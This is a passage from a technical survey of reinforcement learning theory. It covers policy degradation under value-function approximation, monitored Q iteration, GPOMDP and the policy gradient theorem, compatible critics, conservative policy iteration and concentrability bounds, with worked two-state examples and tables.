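TD(1) could not have succeeded, because the heights and the feature are never negative, so the least-squares weight has to be positive, just as in the two-state problem. STD(1) was almost as certain to succeed. The torque determines the next state, so the target for each pair is the whole value of the state that the controller chose, which is positive. The controller always chose the state with the smaller feature, so the weight had to be negative. If STD(1) had been trained on the opposite controller, the weight would have been positive by the same reasoning. The acrobot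 is good evidence that STD(λ) preserves the policy it is trained on, but no evidence that it can distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

### Stopping before the policy gets worse

Training on pairs of sibling states requires knowing where the other action would have led, and few problems have only two actions in each state. Gabel and Riedmiller (2006), in *Reducing Policy Degradation in Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, kept the training objective unchanged and tried to detect when the policy was at its best during training.

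Their task was to schedule jobs on three machines with as little delay past the due dates as possible. Two machines followed fixed rules, such as taking the job with the earliest due date first. On the third, an agent used Q-learning with a neural network to learn which waiting job to process next. They tracked the squared Bellman error, the mean squared difference between each estimate and its target from one Bellman update. This error fell throughout training, but the average delay fell at first and then rose.

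The delay also rose on the scheduling problems that the agent was training on, so overfitting, where a network fits its training examples better but does worse on new ones, does not seem to explain the increase. The effect was negligible in only one of the experiments. However, Bellman error measures how consistent the estimates are with each other, so it can fall without the estimates getting closer to the true values.

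One known remedy was to simulate every policy that appears during training and keep the best, which is extremely slow. Gabel and Riedmiller's method, monitored Q iteration, replaces the simulations with a check on rankings:

1. The agent explores and stores its experience.
2. Q-learning runs on the stored experience alone, with a table, until it has a value for each state and action in the data.
3. The method keeps only those states in which the agent has tried a substantial share of the available actions.
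4. A network trains on the remaining table entries by ordinary least squares.
5. Throughout training, the method computes the index error, which is the average difference between an action's rank in the table and its rank according to the network. It returns the network from the moment when this was lowest.

Suppose the table lists costs of 10, 20 and 30 for three jobs. A network that estimates 100, 200 and 300 has a large squared error, but it keeps the jobs in order, so its index error is 0. A network that estimates 16, 15 and 30 has a small squared error but swaps the first two jobs, so its index error is 2/3.

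They trained both methods on between 1,000 and 40,000 episodes and measured the delay on new scheduling problems, where lower is better.

| Rules on the two fixed machines | Q-learning, average | Monitored, average | Q-learning, worst | Monitored, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest due date, longest job | 93.2 | 92.1 | 100.5 | 95.3 |
| Earliest due date, least slack | 31.1 | 26.3 | 36.9 | 28.3 |
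| Longest job, shortest job | 130.9 | 103.8 | 146.7 | 115.9 |
| Least slack, shortest job | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The average delay fell by 21% in the third setting and by 15% in the second, but by less than 4% in the other two. The monitored results also depended less on the length of training. Q-learning did find the best single policy in the second setting, with a delay of 24.8 against 25.4, but it found that policy within the first few hundred episodes and then lost it. Identifying which policy to keep would have required exhaustive simulation.

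The gain may not all come from stopping at the right time, because one method learns as it goes while the other fits a fixed table. The index error also counts confusing two nearly equally urgent jobs as much as confusing two whose urgency differs more, unlike the loss that Gabillon and colleagues later used in Tetris. The check also depends on the accuracy of the table, which comes from a finite sample of experience. Gabel and Riedmiller assumed that the table ranks the actions correctly in the states they kept, and acknowledged that this would sometimes be false.

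## 1999 to 2001: policy search as the response

Differential training, STD(λ) and monitored Q iteration all keep the value function and change how an algorithm trains it or when training stops. In a 1999 report, Baxter and Bartlett proposed direct reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the gradient of its average reward with respect to its parameters and adjusts them to increase that reward. The parameters may be the weights of a value function, but training adjusts them to improve the policy that the function generates, not to make the function more accurate.

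Their main argument was that a small enough step along the gradient is guaranteed to raise the average reward, whereas nearly all value-function methods cannot guarantee an improvement at any step. In the conference version, Baxter and Bartlett added that it is often far easier to design a good class of policies than a good class of value functions, because people often know how to act without knowing the value of their actions.

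Gradient-based policy search cannot use greedy policies, because the gradient of their return is zero where small parameter changes leave the policy unchanged and undefined where the policy switches. Baxter and Bartlett therefore used stochastic policies, whose action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

### Gradient ascent on the two-state problem

In the two-state problem, suppose the agent takes the good action with a probability that depends smoothly on the single weight $w$:

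$$p = \sigma(-w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}.$$

This is still a policy based on the value function. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{lookahead value}/\tau}$, with $\tau = \gamma/3$. The gradient takes two steps:

1. The agent moves to state 2, which gives the reward of 1, with probability $\tfrac23 p + \tfrac13(1-p)$, whatever state it is in. The average reward is therefore $\eta = \tfrac13 + \tfrac{p}{3}$.
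2. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $w$ is $-p(1-p)$, so the derivative of $\eta$ is $-\tfrac13 p(1-p)$.

The derivative is negative for every $w$, so gradient ascent always lowers the weight, which moves the policy towards the optimal one. The table shows a run with a step size of 1, starting from $w=1$, the weight where TD(1) ended at $\gamma=3/5$. The last column gives the weighted mean-squared error against the optimal policy's values, as in the earlier table for this problem.

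| Steps (approximate) | Weight | Probability of good action | Average reward | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 26 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 9 |
| 90 | −3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 33 |
| 490 | −5 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 73 |

The policy gets better at every step while the value estimate gets worse, the reverse of what happened under TD(1).

The run also shows how slow the method can be. No finite weight gives exactly the optimal policy, and after $t$ steps the average reward is still about $1/t$ below the maximum of 2/3. Learning is much slower when the policy strongly favors the wrong action. At $w=10$, the agent takes the good action about once in 22,000 choices, and it needs about 66,000 steps just to reach $w=0$. Policy iteration with exact values would go from the worst policy to the best in one round.

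### Estimating the gradient from experience

In a larger problem the agent has no formula for $\eta$ and has to estimate the gradient from what happens to it. The likelihood-ratio method, which statisticians proposed in the 1960s, makes this possible. Suppose an outcome $x$ has probability $q(\theta,x)$, which depends on the parameters $\theta$, and earns a reward $r(x)$. Then

$$\nabla \eta = \sum_x r(x)\,\nabla q(\theta,x) = \sum_x q(\theta,x)\; r(x)\,\frac{\nabla q(\theta,x)}{q(\theta,x)}.$$

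The last expression is an average over outcomes, so one can estimate it by sampling outcomes, multiplying each reward by the ratio $\nabla q/q$, and averaging. If the outcome is a sequence of states and actions, its probability is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the ratio becomes a sum of terms $\nabla\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, one per action, and the agent doesn't need a model of the transitions.

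In the two-state problem, the ratio is $-(1-p)$ for the good action and $p$ for the bad one. At $p=1/2$, each reward after a good action counts as −1/2 and each reward after a bad action as +1/2. Rewards follow good actions twice as often as bad ones, so the average is −1/12, which is the exact derivative.

Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm REINFORCE used this method for tasks that divide into episodes. Later versions for endless tasks added up the ratios over the time between visits to a particular state. Their estimates become noisier as that time grows, and an agent that sees only part of the state may not recognise when it has returned to the chosen one.

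### GPOMDP line by line

Baxter and Bartlett designed GPOMDP to avoid this reliance on a recurring state. The name comes from "gradient" and "partially observable Markov decision process", a decision process in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal it. The algorithm runs a fixed policy for $T$ steps:

1. Set two lists of numbers, $z$ and $\Delta$, to zero. Each is as long as the list of parameters.
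2. Receive an observation $y$ and draw an action $a$ from the policy.
3. Receive the reward $r$ of the state that follows.
4. Replace $z$ with $\beta z + \nabla\pi(a\mid y)/\pi(a\mid y)$.
5. Move $\Delta$ towards $r z$ so that it remains the average of all the products $rz$ so far.
6. Go back to step 2. After $T$ steps, return $\Delta$ as the estimated gradient.

Step 4 keeps a record of recent actions that fades at a rate set by $\beta$, where $0 \le \beta < 1$. The first reward after an action counts in full towards that action, the next is multiplied by $\beta$, the one after that by $\beta^2$, and so on.

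The true gradient includes all of an action's later effects. Fading the record leaves some of them out, which biases the estimate. Letting $\beta$ approach 1 removes the bias but adds noise from many rewards that the action had little to do with. Baxter and Bartlett proved that the bias is at most a constant times $\tau(1-\beta)$, where $\tau$ is now the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. The variance grows like $1/(1-\beta)^2$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound on the bias tenfold and multiplies the variance by about 100.

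Some bias is tolerable, because any direction within 90° of the true gradient raises the average reward if the step is small enough. In the two-state problem there is no bias, even at $\beta=0$, because the next state does not depend on the current one, so an action can affect only the next reward.

The parameter $\beta$ plays a different role from the discount factor $\gamma$, which is part of the objective. Baxter and Bartlett showed that the choice of $\gamma$ does not matter for their purpose. The discounted return averaged over the states that a policy visits is always $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so the same parameters maximise this average and $\eta$.

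### The companion experiments

*Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* tests two ways of using policy-gradient estimates. The on-line algorithm changes the parameters after every step. The off-line algorithm, CONJPOMDP, runs the policy for longer to get a better estimate, then searches along the estimated direction for the point where the gradient along that direction changes sign. It could also look for this point by comparing the rewards of two policies, but the closer the two are, the longer it would have to simulate them to tell which is better.

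The first test was the three-state problem on which TD(1) is certain to abandon the optimal policy. Started from small random weights, a policy using the same two features reliably reached the optimal average reward of 0.8 after about 100 steps with the off-line algorithm and about 1,000 with the on-line one. The on-line algorithm did not reach it reliably with step sizes much larger than 10.

The second task was to push a puck around a flat square to a target that moved every 30 seconds, with a small neural network as the policy. Early in training the weights tended to grow so large that the gradient almost vanished, as it does at $w=10$ in the two-state problem. A penalty on large weights mostly solved this but slowed learning. Of 100 runs, 96 came close to the best performance the network seemed capable of. Three of the four failures came from the search overshooting.

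The third test shows what a biased gradient does. A phone company has a link that can carry ten calls, and three types of call pay 1, 2 and 4. The best policy turns away the lowest-paying calls when fewer than three places are free, and earns 0.804 per step. The best policy in the class used in the test earns 0.8. With $\beta=0$, training raised the reward from 0.691 to 0.784 in under 2,000 steps, but a policy that accepts every call earns the same 0.784. Accepting a low-paying call brings an immediate reward, and the gradient estimate at $\beta=0$ ignores the loss from turning away a better call later. At the starting parameters, the estimated derivative for the lowest-paying calls had the wrong sign until $\beta$ reached about 0.93. Getting from 98% to 99% of the best reward took $\beta=0.9$ and around 500,000 steps.

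In the fourth experiment, the puck had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. All 100 runs succeeded after about 40 million steps, but the designers had helped by training one network for the valley and another for the plateau above it.

These results show that policy search can find good policies with simple inputs and little tuning. They are weak evidence that policy search beats value-function methods, because the paper has no value-function results for the three larger problems. The paper also acknowledges that value-function methods often converge much faster.

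### The policy gradient theorem

Actor-critic methods, which use a learned value function (the critic) to speed up the search for a good policy (the actor), were already an old idea. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues worked out when a policy gradient estimated with a critic is still correct.

They started from the instability of greedy policies. An arbitrarily small change in an action's estimated value can decide whether the agent takes it, and they described these abrupt changes in the policy as a key obstacle to proving convergence. In the two-state problem, moving $w$ from 0.01 to −0.01 raises the greedy policy's average reward from 1/3 to 2/3, but raises the smooth policy's by less than 0.002.

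Their central result is a formula for the gradient:

$$\nabla\eta = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the on-policy distribution. In the average-reward setting, $Q^\pi$ adds up the amounts by which future rewards exceed $\eta$, so $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - \eta + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')$. The surprising part is that no term for the change in $d(s)$ appears, although changing the policy does change which states the agent visits. The proof shows where it goes:

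1. Differentiate $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)Q^\pi(s,a)$. This gives $\nabla V^\pi(s) = \sum_a [\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q^\pi(s,a)]$.
2. Rewards and transitions do not depend on the parameters, so $\nabla Q^\pi(s,a) = -\nabla\eta + \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\nabla V^\pi(s')$.
3. Put this into step 1 and solve for $\nabla\eta$. In each state, it equals $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$, plus the expected $\nabla V^\pi$ at the next state, minus $\nabla V^\pi$ at the current state.
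4. Average over states with weights $d(s)$. An agent following the policy is equally likely to be in a given state now and one step later, so the last two terms cancel.

An agent that follows its policy automatically samples states in proportion to $d(s)$, so it needs only an estimate of $Q^\pi$. REINFORCE uses the return that followed as this estimate. The return is correct on average but so noisy that Sutton and colleagues described REINFORCE as learning much more slowly than methods with value functions.

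### Compatible critics

Replacing $Q^\pi$ with a learned estimate would normally bias the gradient. Sutton and colleagues found a class of critics for which it does not. The critic must be a weighted sum of the ratios that already appear in the likelihood-ratio method:

$$f(s,a) = v\cdot\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

with weights $v$ that minimise the mean-squared error against $Q^\pi$ under the on-policy distribution. At the minimum, the critic's remaining errors are uncorrelated with its features. These features are the same ratios that multiply $Q^\pi$ in the gradient, so the errors contribute exactly zero.

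Such a critic's estimates can be far from the true $Q$ values. In the two-state problem with $p=1/2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted $Q$ values lie between 49.3 and 50.7, but the compatible critic estimates 0.165 for the good action and −0.165 for the bad one in both states. Its mean-squared error is about 2,500, yet the formula gives the same result, −0.0825, with these estimates as with the true $Q$ values.

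The critic's estimates average to zero under the policy in every state, so the critic approximates Baird's advantages. Sutton and colleagues concluded that a critic has to get the relative values of actions right within each state, but not their absolute values or the variation between states that used up the capacity of Anderson's one-unit network.

"Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation" gave the first proof that a form of policy iteration with general function approximation converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof covers any smooth class of policies, but it requires a compatible critic that is fully fitted before each policy update. According to the paper, John Tsitsiklis suggested that a critic linear in the gradient of the log policy may be the only kind that is compatible. A separate neural network generally is not.

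### The true value function is not the best critic

The remaining problem is noise in the gradient estimates. In 2000 Baxter and Bartlett called the belief that gradient methods have unacceptably high variance "folklore" and wrote that the reasons for it were unclear. A year later, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter acknowledged in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* that GPOMDP can have high variance, and they looked for the best way to reduce it.

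They considered a critic $\hat V$ that replaces the sampled rewards, so the gradient estimate is the average over time of

$$\frac{\nabla\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,\hat V(s_{t+1}).$$

The expected squared error of this estimate is at most a constant divided by $T$, times the variance of the expression, plus the squared bias. This bound does not include the distance between $\hat V$ and the true values, and minimising that distance does not in general minimise the bound.

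Their simplest example is a problem in which every state gives the same reward $c$, so the policy makes no difference and the gradient is zero. The true value of every state is $c/(1-\beta)$, and using it as the critic gives gradient estimates that are zero only on average. A critic that assigns 0 to every state is wrong everywhere, but its gradient estimate is always exactly zero, with no bias or variance.

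The two-state problem allows a fuller comparison. At $p=1/2$ and $\beta=0.99$, the correct gradient is −0.083, and critics with different values for the two states give these results:

| Critic's values for states 1 and 2 | Largest error | Average gradient estimate | Variance of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5, 50.5 (true values) | 0 | −0.083 | 625 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 50 | −0.083 | 0.056 |
| 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 625 |
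| 50.5, 49.5 | 1 | +0.083 | 625 |
| 59.8, 29.9 (best fit with one feature) | 20.6 | +2.49 | 553 |

The critic that is off by 50 in both states matches the precision of the true value function's estimate with about 11,000 times fewer samples. The critic that is off by only 0.5 gives no information about which way to move, and the one that is off by 1 gives the wrong direction. The last row uses the single feature of Baxter and Bartlett's example, and an actor that relies on this fit moves towards the worst policy. Policy degradation can therefore still occur when the policy is separate from the value function, if the critic's errors distort the difference in value between states.

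A related technique keeps the sampled rewards and subtracts a baseline, a number that may depend on the observation but not on the action. Subtracting it never changes the average estimate. The baseline is usually the average value, but Greensmith and colleagues showed that the baseline that minimizes variance weights each value by the squared ratio $(\nabla\pi/\pi)^2$, which gives rare actions more influence. In the two-state problem with $p=0.9$ and the true values as the critic, the average-value baseline leaves about a third more variance than the best one.

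Greensmith and colleagues ran their experiments on the three-state problem with $\beta=0.95$. Subtracting the average value made the gradient estimates more accurate, and the best baseline improved them further. A critic trained to minimise the error bound also did better than the true value function. When the algorithm had to learn while estimating the gradient, learned baselines still helped clearly, and learned critics helped except in very long runs, probably because the critic's bias does not average out. They called these results preliminary, and they measured the accuracy of the gradient, not the reward of the resulting policies.

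### When gradient ascent finds the best policy

The local guarantees of 2000 and 2001 ensure only that the gradient goes to zero or that the average reward ends up near a local maximum, which may be far below the best available. They also require small steps, and how small they must be depends on quantities that the agent does not know. Conservative policy iteration, published in 2002, gave one of the first explicit rules for choosing the step size.

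Global convergence results came much later. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves convergence to the optimal policy for tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for each state-action pair. For restricted classes that may not contain the optimal policy, its guarantees depend on an average approximation error and on how well the agent explores.

Convergence can still take impractically long. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems for tabular softmax policies, which choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. On these problems, the number of steps is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds with exact gradients, a reasonable starting policy and starting states that make exploration easy,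 so neither noise nor poor exploration explains the delay.

Changing the objective or the form of the policy can help. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) adds a bonus for randomness and shows that the gap to the optimal reward plus bonus then shrinks exponentially, including in settings with continuous states and actions. The policy that maximises this sum is still somewhat random. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) replaces the softmax function and gives guarantees with explicit constants for tabular policies trained on sampled gradients.

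For restricted classes, the most informative results concern problems with one state and several actions. The usual bounds there add an approximation error, which measures how well the features can fit the rewards, to the loss. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2023, showed that this error does not predict whether training succeeds. They used four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and gave them the same four pairs of features in different orders:

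| Features of the actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Approximation error | Ordinary gradient ends at | Natural gradient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.2 | 9 | 9 |
| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.3 | 8 | 9 |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.6 | 9 | 8 |

In a one-state problem, each natural-gradient step adds the least-squares weights for the rewards to the policy's parameters, so the policy approaches the greedy policy for the best fit. The natural gradient fails in the last row because the best fit there gives the actions values of −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, which puts the second-best action first. Mei and colleagues proved that the natural gradient finds the best action if and only if that action comes first in the least-squares fit. Natural-gradient policy search with these features can therefore fail in the same way as fitting values.

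The ordinary gradient does not depend on the best fit. It succeeds if some weighting of the features ranks all the actions in order of reward and the features also meet a condition called non-domination. In the middle row, no weighting gives the right order, and training ends on the action worth 8 because both neighbouring actions are worse.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) showed that softmax policy gradient can fail to find the best action even when its features can fit the rewards exactly. In one example, three actions with rewards of 12, 8 and 4 have features (8,0), (2,5) and (2,1), and the weights 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly. But if training starts from the weights −3 and −1.2, the agent almost always takes the worst action and practically never the best. It improves by raising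 the second weight, which favours the middle action over the worst one but also makes the best action rarer. It eventually settles on the middle action, with a reward of 8.

When the conditions on the features hold, Lin and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best action even with noisy rewards, and that the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ if the step size is small enough. They also proved convergence for any constant step size. These results cover single-state problems, where an action has no later consequences and does not change which data the agent sees next.

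## 2002 to 2014: conditions under which average accuracy protects the policy

With only one state, a new policy faces the same choice as the old one, but with many states it can take the agent to states that the old policy's data hardly cover. Between 2002 and 2014, researchers worked out how much this can degrade the policy and when a small average error in the value estimate is still enough to protect it.

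Suppose a problem has two states, H and L. In H the agent can stay, for a reward of 1, or leave for L, for a reward of 2. In L it can return to H or remain, and it earns nothing either way. The old policy stays in H and would return from L, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ its values are 10 for H and 9 for L. Leaving H once and then following the old policy is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$, slightly more than staying. The best policy always leaves H and returns from L, which is worth about 10.53 from H.

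If the agent starts in H, the old policy never visits L, so the mean-squared error weighted by the on-policy distribution can be zero whatever the estimate for L is. Suppose that estimate is 11 instead of 9. The greedy policy then leaves H, earns 2 and stays in L forever, because L has a higher estimated value than H. Its return is 2, down from 10.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact formula for such changes. It uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any starting state $s_0$,

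$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$, where a visit after $t$ steps counts $\gamma^t$ as much as a visit at the start. The proof is short:

1. The advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$.
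2. Multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add it up along a path that the new policy takes. The term $\gamma^{t+1}V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ from each step cancels against the last term of the next step.
3. Only the discounted rewards and $-V^\pi(s_0)$ are left. The rewards average $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$, because the new policy chose the path.

In the example, leaving H has an advantage of 0.1 and remaining in L has an advantage of $8.1 - 9 = -0.9$. The new policy leaves H once and then remains in L at every later step, so the lemma gives $0.1 - 0.9\,(0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.1 - 8.1 = -8$, which is the actual loss.

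The formula uses the old policy's advantages, which data from that policy can supply, but its weights come from the new policy. The greedy policy's advantage averages 0.1 over the states that the old policy visits, so the change looks like an improvement. Kakade and Langford called this problem a measure mismatch. It also affects the end of training, because the distance to the optimum depends on the advantages in states that an optimal policy visits. Those advantages can be large even if no action looks better than the current policy's in the states that the current policy visits.

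### Conservative policy iteration

Their remedy was to take only a small part of the greedy policy at a time. If $\pi'$ is the greedy policy, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

The agent follows the greedy policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step and the old policy otherwise. In the example, the return from H is $10\,(1 + 0.1\alpha - 0.9\alpha^2)$. At $\alpha = 1$ this is 2, but any positive $\alpha$ below 1/9 improves on the old policy's return of 10, and the best choice is 1/18. Small values of $\alpha$ help because the benefit requires only one greedy action, leaving H, and so grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the damage requires two, leaving H and then remaining in L, and so grows with $\alpha^2$.

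The general argument has the same form. Let $\bar A$ be the policy advantage, which is the advantage of $\pi'$ averaged over the states that the old policy visits. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of the average advantage of $\pi'$ in any single state.

1. The old policy's own average advantage is zero in every state, so at each step the mixture's expected advantage is $\alpha$ times that of $\pi'$.
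2. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, the agent has made all of its first $t$ choices with the old policy, and its state then has the same distribution as under the old policy.
3. Otherwise it may be anywhere, which can lower the expected advantage at that step by at most $2\alpha M$.

Adding this up over all steps gives

$$V^{\pi_{\text{new}}} - V^{\pi} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big),$$

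where both values are averages over the starting states. At $\alpha=1$ the penalty inside the brackets is $2\gamma M$, so the total penalty has the same form as the loss in the maximum-error bounds. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the penalty vanishes faster than the gain.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a step size of $\alpha = (1-\gamma)^2\bar A/(4R)$ guarantees a gain of at least $(1-\gamma)\bar A^2/(8R)$. (Kakade and Langford's formulas differ because they multiply all values by $1-\gamma$.) In the example, this step size is 1/8,000, far below the best step size. The guaranteed gain is about 0.00006, and the actual gain is twice that.

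The full algorithm needs a tolerance $\kappa$ and a restart distribution, which is a choice of starting states from which the agent can begin again whenever it likes:

1. Obtain a policy $\pi'$ whose policy advantage is within $\kappa$ of the highest possible.
2. Estimate this policy advantage to within $\kappa/3$, by running simulations from the restart distribution.
3. If the estimate is below $2\kappa/3$, stop and return $\pi$.
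4. Otherwise, subtract $\kappa/3$ from the estimate to be safe, mix in $\pi'$ with the step size above, and go back to step 1.

With high probability, every update improves the average return from the restart distribution, and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/((1-\gamma)^2\kappa^2)$ rounds, regardless of the number of states. When it stops, no policy has a policy advantage of $2\kappa$ or more. The limit can still be large, for example 720,000 rounds when $\gamma=0.9$, rewards are at most 1 and $\kappa=0.1$.

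Ordinary regression can carry out step 1. Suppose it predicts the advantage of each action in each state. If the largest error over the actions, averaged over the visited states, is below $\kappa/2$, then the greedy policy for the predictions is good enough. The maximum error over all states no longer matters.

The distribution still does. The returned policy's loss against an optimal policy is at most

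$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $d^{\pi^*}$ is the share of time that an optimal policy spends in each state, from the starting states that matter, and $d^\pi$ is that of the returned policy from the restart distribution. The ratio is large if an optimal policy spends much of its time where the training data are thin. A more uniform restart distribution keeps it down. If half the runs in the example start in L, the old policy spends 5% of its discounted time there, and the wrong estimate of 11 adds 0.2 to the weighted error instead of nothing. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where good policies go. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a page on Langford's website, lists the result as a reduction of reinforcement learning to regression, given an oracle for the optimal state distribution.

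Restarts also address a problem that Kakade and Langford identified with policy gradients. In a row of 50 states where two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it, an agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until then its gradient estimate is zero, which is close to the true gradient in size but gives no information about its direction. In a two-state example, progress in one state cut visits to the other, where the agent still had to learn, from 20% of steps to as few as one in ten million, and the average reward stayed flat for a very long time.

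In Baxter and Bartlett's two-state problem, conservative policy iteration keeps an optimal policy. The bad action is still greedy for the fitted values, but the simulations in step 2 show that its advantage at $\gamma=3/5$ is −0.2, so the algorithm stops. If the algorithm starts from the worst policy, the bad action is again greedy and its advantage is zero, so the algorithm stops there too. The simulations prevent degradation, but they evaluate only the action that is greedy for the fitted values, so they cannot find an improvement that requires a different action.

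This protection depends on where the advantage estimates come from. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) warns that conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy if the evaluation error is very large, but adds that the agent needs estimates only in the states it visits, where simulations can make them as accurate as necessary.

### Concentrability

Kakade and Langford changed the algorithm, whereas Rémi Munos asked when a small average error is enough to make the ordinary algorithms safe. He derived bounds in terms of squared error for approximate policy iteration in 2003 and for approximate value iteration in 2005. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, Szepesvari and Munos argue that a good fit over the whole state space is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Munos gave the fullest account for value iteration in *Performance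 Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (2007).

The bounds involve two distributions over states. The training distribution $\mu$ weights the states in each fit, and the distribution $\nu$ gives the starting states from which one judges the final policy. Between them stands the concentrability coefficient, which measures how far any policy could carry the agent away from the training data:

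1. Start from $\nu$ and let the agent take $m$ steps, with any policy at each step.
2. For each state, divide the probability that the agent is there by the state's share in $\mu$.
3. Call the largest such ratio, over all states and all sequences of policies, $c(m)$.
4. Average over $m$ with weights that sum to 1:

$$C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m\ge1} m\,\gamma^{m-1}\,c(m).$$

If the root of the weighted mean-squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round of approximate value iteration, then the root-mean-square loss over the starting states is eventually at most

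$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon.$$

Apart from the factor $\sqrt C$, this is the classical bound with an average error in place of the maximum error. The loss from a starting state is at most a discounted sum of the fitting errors in the states that the agent might reach. If the agent reaches each state at most $C$ times as often as that state appears in the training data, the mean-squared error over the states it reaches is at most $C$ times the mean-squared error on the training data.

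Munos discusses several cases in which both distributions are uniform. With a million states and $\gamma=0.9$ they give these figures:

| Problem | Coefficient $C$ | Bound as a multiple of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every action leads to a completely random state | 1 | 180 |
| Every policy only shuffles the states, so no two lead to the same next state | 1 | 180 |
| A row of states where the agent moves left or right | at most 18.1 | at most 766 |
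| Some policy sends the agent from every state to the same one | 1,000,000 | 180,000 |

The last case is the worst possible with uniform distributions, because the agent may spend all its time in a state that makes up a millionth of the training data. If the training data leave out a state the agent can reach, as in the example with H and L, the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

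In the third problem, an action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The two end states give a reward of 1 per step forever, and all other states give 0. Even a policy that always goes left moves at most 0.9 millionths of the total probability into the left end at each step, so $c(m) \le 1 + 0.9m$ for a row of any length.

Munos used this row to compare the two kinds of bound. Suppose the row has 10,000 states and the value function is approximated by a straight line. The line with the least maximum error has a value of 1/2 everywhere. It is off by 1/2 in each round, so the classical bound on the loss is 90, although no value exceeds 10. The line with the least average absolute error is zero everywhere and is wrong only at the two ends, so its average error is 0.0002. The average-error bound, which contains $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$ for absolute errors,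 limits the average loss to about 0.65.

The average loss here is below 0.02, even in the worst case. A constant estimate makes every policy greedy, including one that walks away from the ends, but only the few starting states near an end can earn much. An agent that starts right next to an end and walks away from it loses 8.9 of a possible 8.9. A small average error protects the average return, but protecting the return from a particular starting state requires giving that state more weight in $\nu$, which raises $C$.

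A small coefficient isn't enough either. In Baxter and Bartlett's problem, if the fit weights the two states by how often the optimal policy visits them, 1/3 and 2/3, no policy can make a state more than twice as likely as in the training data, so $C=2$. But at $\gamma=3/5$, approximate value iteration with these weights settles at $w=1$, where the fit misses its targets by 1 in both states. The bound is then about 10.6, although the best and worst policies differ by only 0.5. The training data cover the states the new policy visits, but the function class cannot represent the Bellman updates well enough for the bound to be useful.

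Modern theory therefore uses two separate conditions. Jamieson's 2026 university course *CSE 542* pairs concentrability with the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest error that can remain when the best function in the class is used to fit one Bellman update of any function in the class. If the inherent Bellman error is zero, enough data can make every fit as accurate as desired, and concentrability then ensures that accurate fits lead to a good policy.

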